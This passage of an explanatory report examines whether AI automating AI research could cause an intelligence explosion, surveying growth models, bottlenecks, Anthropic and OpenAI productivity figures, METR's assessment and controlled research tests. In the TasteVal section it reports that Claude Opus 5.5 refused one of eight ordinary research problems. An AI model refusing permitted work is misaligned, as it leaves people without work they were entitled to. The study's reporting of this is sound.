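The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, which covers every stage of training, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that number in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than algorithms are improving, each improvement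 takes more effort than the calibration assumes.

Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and only a first draft, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. But critics cited in Hyperdimensional noted that the company's spending on computing power seems to have grown even faster, and the condition is about progress when such inputs are held fixed.

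Ramez Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Most of the difference could come from what each counts as a gain in research. The 9% figure comes from treating a fourfold uplift for engineers as a fourfold gain in the productivity of all research. But research also uses chips, and by one estimate researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of training a model. With that share, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 1.6 times. That is roughly 3% a point, a fifth of the threshold, so the loop would be about five times too weak, which is the optimistic end of Naam's range.

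In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam relies on similar evidence from OpenAI, whose researchers each used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The match between the two figures of 1.6 is partly luck. Experiments can also become more valuable, so counting them may miss part of the gain. Naam calls his calibration tentative.

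These inputs are too uncertain for anyone to use the model to predict when an acceleration would happen, or to say with confidence which side of the threshold a company is on. The model is still useful for rejecting arguments that progress must fade because of diminishing returns or must explode because of full automation, since each of these factors determines only part of the result. To reduce the uncertainty, AI companies would need to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

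### What could run short

A company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether extra labour can make up for scarce computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above one, good researchers can largely make up for running fewer experiments by designing and choosing them better, but if it is below one, additional researchers soon end up waiting for chips.

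Whitfill and Wu collected data on pay, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards it so strongly that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But raw computing power may matter less to researchers than the number of experiments they can run at close to the size of the best current models. Those models kept growing, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

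If labour can replace computing power, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it cannot, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as they accumulate, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu cannot tell from their data which version is right. They assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. A company could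 get a better answer by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Computing power may also limit how much a good algorithm helps. According to one study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year in small training runs and 2.5 in the largest. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent methods that they lack the computing power to use. But companies that expect ever larger computers have little reason to look for methods that suit small ones, so the pattern may reflect what people chose to study.

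Data could run short as well. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and the study that Patel helped fund supports this. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect AI to get round the problem. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a model can write thousands of problems, keep the answers that pass the check and train on them. Models can also practise in simulated environments, much as AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Both methods work less well where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Optimists expect automated researchers to find a method that learns from as few examples as people need, but that will probably take a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering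 of pretraining data brings a one-time gain, while AI could perhaps keep producing new practice environments.

Human judgement matters most where trial and error is expensive. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect AI agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because trying another idea costs little. Full-size tests of pretraining are slow and expensive, so choosing what to try there may need deep human thought. People's advantage in making these choices may be shrinking, since Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026.

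If AI speeds up only the easy parts of AI research, progress may jump and then stall on the parts that AI has not improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a 2026 post in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas show that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more research money than the one before. They also estimate a model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but the 0.4 in the worked example already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and a strong enough loop through AI can still bring the total above one. Rising costs become a separate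 problem if companies can no longer pay them, because spending on AI cannot outgrow the whole economy for ever.

### Models in which progress explodes

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from a later point, when AI does all AI research and the number of chips is fixed. Better software then produces more research labour. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to run each AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Progress accelerates if the doubled workforce finds the next doubling of software efficiency in less time than the previous one took, even though it is harder to find.

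To judge whether it would, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. They use a halving time of six months for both. The number of human researchers in the field, which is their measure of effort, probably grew more slowly. If so, a workforce that grew as fast as software efficiency would be more than enough to keep progress going, and AI could improve dramatically within months.

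This conclusion is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks. Efficiency that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both grow threefold. They also estimate today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. Full automation would bring progress to the threshold at best on their assumptions, and beyond it on Eth and Davidson's.

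Karthik Tadepalli's model in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes gains in capability, which let AI do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which produce more research per unit of computing power on tasks that AI already does. An explosion needs both to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is almost exactly on the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of his many simulations with different plausible inputs. This figure mostly reflects how little is known about the inputs, since uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

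Eth and Davidson recognise that fixed computing power limits experiments and that training a new model can take months. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same chips could run more of them, and faster. But on Whitfill and Wu's second version, if a company uses every gain in efficiency to build a better top model, an experiment close to the level of that model takes up as large a share of its chips as before. The reply therefore works only if small experiments remain a good guide to large models.

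Naam questions the assumption that twice as many AI researchers would produce about twice as much research. If output rises with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.1, doubling it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam reads the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents as showing even weaker gains on hard problems, where each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount or less. About 10,000 agents worked at once on OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, but we can't tell from that number how much the last 9,000 contributed. Naam accepts that agents working on independent jobs can bring proportional gains. An AI company has many such jobs, so results from teams working on one hard problem probably understate what a large automated workforce could do for it.

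Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) drop the assumption that chips are fixed. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's general result, which is that the loops act together as a single loop, and progress accelerates if their combined strength is more than 1. In this formula, the loop through AI in the case that fizzled counts as 0.5 divided by (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. If the loops through money add only 0.2, the total is 1.03, which is enough for the same AI to sustain an acceleration. But the loops through money are slower than the software loop, because companies have to wait for chip factories, power stations and buildings. They also depend on politics. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

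### How short a cycle can become

Most of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI improves in rounds. A person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a system and get that system working before the improvement can help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

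If every round took at least a day, at most 365 would fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains could never add up to infinity. Singular growth, Ord's term for growth that reaches infinity by a definite date, therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero fast enough. Infinitely many rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter and so on would fit into two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. In the accelerating case in the table, the hundredth doubling would take about nine hours.

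The important rounds seem unlikely to become that short. Ord notes that redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up for a time as machines replaced people and the rounds got shorter, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off.

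This makes a literal singularity unlikely, but very fast change is still possible. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a company would still make a decade of progress each year. Ord's result also limits what the calibrations can prove. Whether growth is singular depends on how the process behaves over its whole course, so an elasticity measured above or below one today is only weak evidence of the outcome.

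### Narrow and broad gains

An acceleration could also stay mostly inside AI research. The loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The wider economy depends on broad capabilities, which are everything else that makes AI useful. Even if algorithms improve faster and faster, broad capabilities will accelerate only if enough of each gain keeps carrying over to them. A better training method may do little for a job that has little data and no automatic way to check the results. The gains would then go first to software, games, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. There could be breakthroughs in mathematics or computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

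A measure of AI ability can rise to infinity even when the ability itself is limited. Ord gives the example of a system that makes mistakes more and more rarely. The average time between its mistakes can rise to infinity just because its share of right answers reaches 100%. METR's time horizon has a similar flaw. An AI with an infinite time horizon would do every task of the kind in the test perfectly, but it might still be unable to learn a new job from a few weeks' experience.

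Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they also describe how a narrow one could become broad. An AI that was good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from few examples, or to keep learning while they work. Those are the abilities models most need for ordinary jobs, so such a discovery could spread the acceleration well beyond AI research, as Patel expects.

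## Measurements from inside the AI companies

Until 2026, outsiders had to guess how much AI was helping to build AI. That year Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on their own research, and in August Anthropic gave METR access to a good deal of its internal data. AI is clearly speeding up work at both companies, but it is much harder to say by how much, or how far people could reduce their involvement.

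### More code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

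A simple calculation supports the warning. If every piece of code still needs as much planning and checking as before, an eightfold rise is possible only if coding previously took at least seven-eighths of an engineer's time. Otherwise, much of the code that engineers now merge must get far less planning and checking per line. Some of it is code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

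In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much more research gets done. Two kinds of explanation fit the figure. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while extra code is worth little, so researchers spend most of the time they save on other things. Alternatively, coding may have sped up less, but extra code is valuable enough for researchers to produce a great deal of it. Researchers get more done in both cases, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

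Anthropic has also tested its models on tasks that are closer to research. It gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

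Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made the better research decision in 64% of comparisons, but it had deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour. When it ran the test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge, another copy of Claude, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that often spots wrong turns is useful for checking a researcher's decisions, but it would have to do much better at moments like the other 127 before it could be trusted to run an investigation alone.

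The extra output has already moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Anthropic's staff now struggle to keep up with the code Claude writes, and they have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

### Asking employees how much faster they are

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October staff said they produced about 12 times as much with the company's most capable internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

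Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and people had put little effort into them. Even a better poll would have a serious problem, because respondents would have to imagine having done the same work without AI, and people are bad at this. METR's trial of software developers had already found that they overestimated their gains. METR (2026) reported that by February 2026 a growing number of developers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI.

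People also tend to think of the tasks AI helps with most. Someone who works 12 times faster on half of the job, and no faster on the rest, gets less than twice as much done. The company gains even less if that person has to wait for chips or for a colleague's review. An answer of 12 could therefore come from a company that moves less than twice as fast, and the rise from four to 12 may be a poor measure of any change in its pace.

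When Anthropic first published the fourfold figure, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question people had been given and how long they had spent on it. The rest of the title says the author would radically shorten their timelines if the figure were true. Anthropic expected the real gain in March to be somewhat lower, but thought many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

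Weak surveys can also be falsely reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The organisation ran 3.1 working days of agent labour for every working day of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some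 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, with and without human help. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Naam took the numbers from the resulting chart. On tasks under 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

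Benchmarks give much longer times. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview at the same success rate is three hours. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the METR time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would give GPT-6 Astra about 11 hours. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added newer figures of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his calculation, the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times too long for OpenAI, and the gap is widening.

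Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a threefold gap.

A time horizon at 80% success is also very sensitive to small changes in reliability when success falls slowly with task length. If success falls by three percentage points each time task length doubles, a model that becomes six points more reliable at every length has four times the horizon. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to fulfil, even an excellent model can have a short horizon, which is why Naam's allowance matters. Researchers may also step in to save a few minutes, even when the agent would have succeeded alone. OpenAI's data therefore do not show that agents are useless for tasks longer than a quarter of an hour.

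The measurements show how much the work still depends on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Naam found the same pattern in a chart from Anthropic, in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

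This is good evidence that an AI company could not yet carry on without its researchers. It is weak evidence of how fast they are working, because an assistant that needs help every hour can still double a person's output, especially if the person runs several at once. OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments per person in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

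### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the pace of a whole company requires something closer to its final product, the models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

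METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, bases its central measurement on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years.

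The new trend is about 29 AECI points a year. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the benchmark time horizon would then double roughly every two months, instead of every four months at the old rate. This conversion assumes that the rule still holds for Anthropic's version of the index and for models this strong. Naam's figures are a reason not to apply the conversion to real research.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. Most of the project's staff now accept that one has happened, though they still disagree among themselves.

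Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a judgement METR calls substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is going twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

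Nearly all of this help comes from AI that assists people. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months, including a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times as more detailed information arrived. If the conclusion is right, the argument that the feedback will soon run into a shortage is much weaker for the coming year.

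METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares these findings with Anthropic's public report in August, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and said the true figure could plausibly be above that. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

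### Other explanations for the faster growth

Outsiders cannot check most of the assessment, which is its most obvious weakness. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. It concedes that the public must now rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

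ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable fear if the conclusions are true. But the redactions leave the public with the AECI scores, which METR could show, and a set of judgements, including the 80% figure, that readers have to take on trust. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

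The AECI consists of tasks that a computer can check easily, which are the ones AI learns fastest, and Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of its benchmarks. METR says this might lead it to overestimate the acceleration, but it has also seen signs that growth in the AECI sometimes understates the growth of real effects. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses it tried, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that the estimate fell either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

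The growth may instead have come in a single jump. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a leap when Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate of progress. METR also had scores for three later models that Anthropic has not released, and these raised its estimate above the 1.7 in Anthropic's own document for the model Haiku 5.5. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and concluded that a jump alone does not fit, but that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and a larger model could explain the jump.

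The normal rate is harder to establish. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in 2024, as Epoch AI had found. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards right answers. The speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so there was one doubling at each company rather than two across the industry. Anthropic may have been late to get the full benefit of the same training method. No one credited AI assistants with the first doubling, since they weren't good enough at the time.

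In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and was growing eightfold a year by spring 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic makes up more of the total, even if neither company grows any faster than before.

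METR partly answers nostalgebraist. It agrees that other factors were important in late 2025 and that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, but says that AI's share has grown since. The trend has been fairly steady, so if METR is right, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, because a new training method usually brings its largest gains early. But a single lasting change in method would be a simpler explanation of a straight line, and outsiders cannot rule it out without the redacted evidence.

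METR's strongest answer concerns computing power. It saw Anthropic's figures for several kinds of training, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power they used did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already adding chips quickly during the slower period, so more chips would explain the faster progress only if their number had begun to grow even faster.

But training is only one use of chips. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. Both findings can be right if the extra money went into experiments, staff and running AI agents. Spending on agents is hard to classify. A sceptic can count it as an input because it is a rising cost, but it also pays for AI's contribution to research. Anyone asking whether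 progress would keep speeding up on a fixed budget has to count it as an input.

### How well models predict text

A second kind of evidence is pretraining loss. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

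*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

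Most of the surprise may come from the first line. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one, and that METR should have included it.

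A rough calculation shows how much such bunching could matter. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, an average of a little over 0.04 a year. The recent rate is less than four times that average. Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which alters the loss per token unless somebody corrects for it.

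OpenAI's explanation is closer to gw's than to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, it attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI could have claimed a larger role for AI if it had wanted to boast about self-improvement.

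The loss record also leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and they too fall over time. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two companies could have the same loss and very different products. The loss record and the AECI therefore can't confirm each other directly, and progress can be slow on one measure while it is fast on the other, as happened at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

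### Sceptical claims from before the autumn

The claim that AI companies are not improving their models any faster is now hard to defend for Anthropic, though a sceptic could still reasonably make it in the spring of 2026. The lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would be barely noticeable, but most of the evidence suggests a figure well above that. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimates imply 1.7, but the bottom of its range implies about 1.2, so Greenblatt's forecast could still turn out to be right.

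The claim that AI helps programmers write more code without improving the models has also lost most of its support, though it was a fair reading of the eightfold figure alone. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, but that probably doesn't explain why scores began rising twice as fast just as AI took over most of the coding.

Naam's claim that AI cannot yet do research without people has held up much better. OpenAI's task data support it, and so does METR's finding that AI mostly helps people work faster. No one has shown that the feedback exceeds about 15% a point, the threshold at which it would sustain itself, because Anthropic's spending was growing while its pace doubled. METR's estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, so it is little evidence of how quickly AI is improving at the rest of the world's work.

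Another year of data should help separate the explanations. If Anthropic was late in adopting a better training method, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate, or more slowly as the gains from that method run out. If AI is now the main cause, the rate should increase again with each stronger model, and OpenAI and Google should see the same acceleration without adopting a new method.

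## Controlled tests of AI on research and professional work

Company records mix AI's contribution with the effects of new chips, new staff and new training methods. In a controlled test, researchers fix the task, the budget and the standard of success before the work starts. AI agents attempted AI research in two such tests in 2026, and the results seem to conflict. Experts rejected everything the agents produced in one test, but in the other a model chose experiments better than experts did.

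### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run, because a program can then grade the result. Much research has no such number, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and ask the paper's authors to review what the agent writes. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

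The two papers they used were both submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The question from the first was whether a language model's "persona" breaks down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust separately by changing the model's weights. The task from the second was to develop an alarm that warns when a certain kind of model for tabular data is losing accuracy because new data differ from the old. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 of credits to run the model, further credits for chips, and free use of the web. It could delegate work to copies of itself (subagents) and get comments from AI reviewing tools.

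The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. They found the choice of data and experiments arbitrary and the writing almost impenetrable. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this part had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. Yet in the same group's earlier project, which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent had already built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store with only two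 errors.

The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into problems. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It tested its most ambitious idea first, on a small hand-picked dataset, then gave it up for something safer when the result was weak. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected its drafts, raising many of the objections that human experts raised later, but the agent added caveats instead of making the new plan it needed. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

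Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team includes both Narayanan and Kapoor, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core members' known doubts about runaway self-improvement could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same faults. But that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, so not every model leaves money unspent.

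A more serious limit is that no person attempted either question under the same conditions. The original authors thought the budget was enough for a substantial attempt, but they had spent months on their own papers and used far more computing power. The agents scored well below the standard of a good conference paper, but it is unknown how a capable researcher would have done in six days.

### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

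*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did compare models with people under equal conditions, but on a different kind of task. The test has eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model, each with a score to improve. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, does the programming, so a model gets no credit for writing code well.

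Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

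Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. A run cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, including salary.

A multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that the results are 2.3 times as good, because progress on a problem usually flattens out. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on a very small gain, and a slightly better researcher can reach the same score in half the time. This helps explain why the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results on the same test has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

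The multiplier is still an important measure for the argument about an intelligence explosion. Chips for experiments are one of the most likely bottlenecks, and a researcher who learns as much from half the chip time has in effect twice as many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the forecasting model mentioned earlier. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that improving experimental judgement would by itself cause runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as fast in full-size AI development as it does on problems that need one chip and can usually be scored by a program in under ten minutes.

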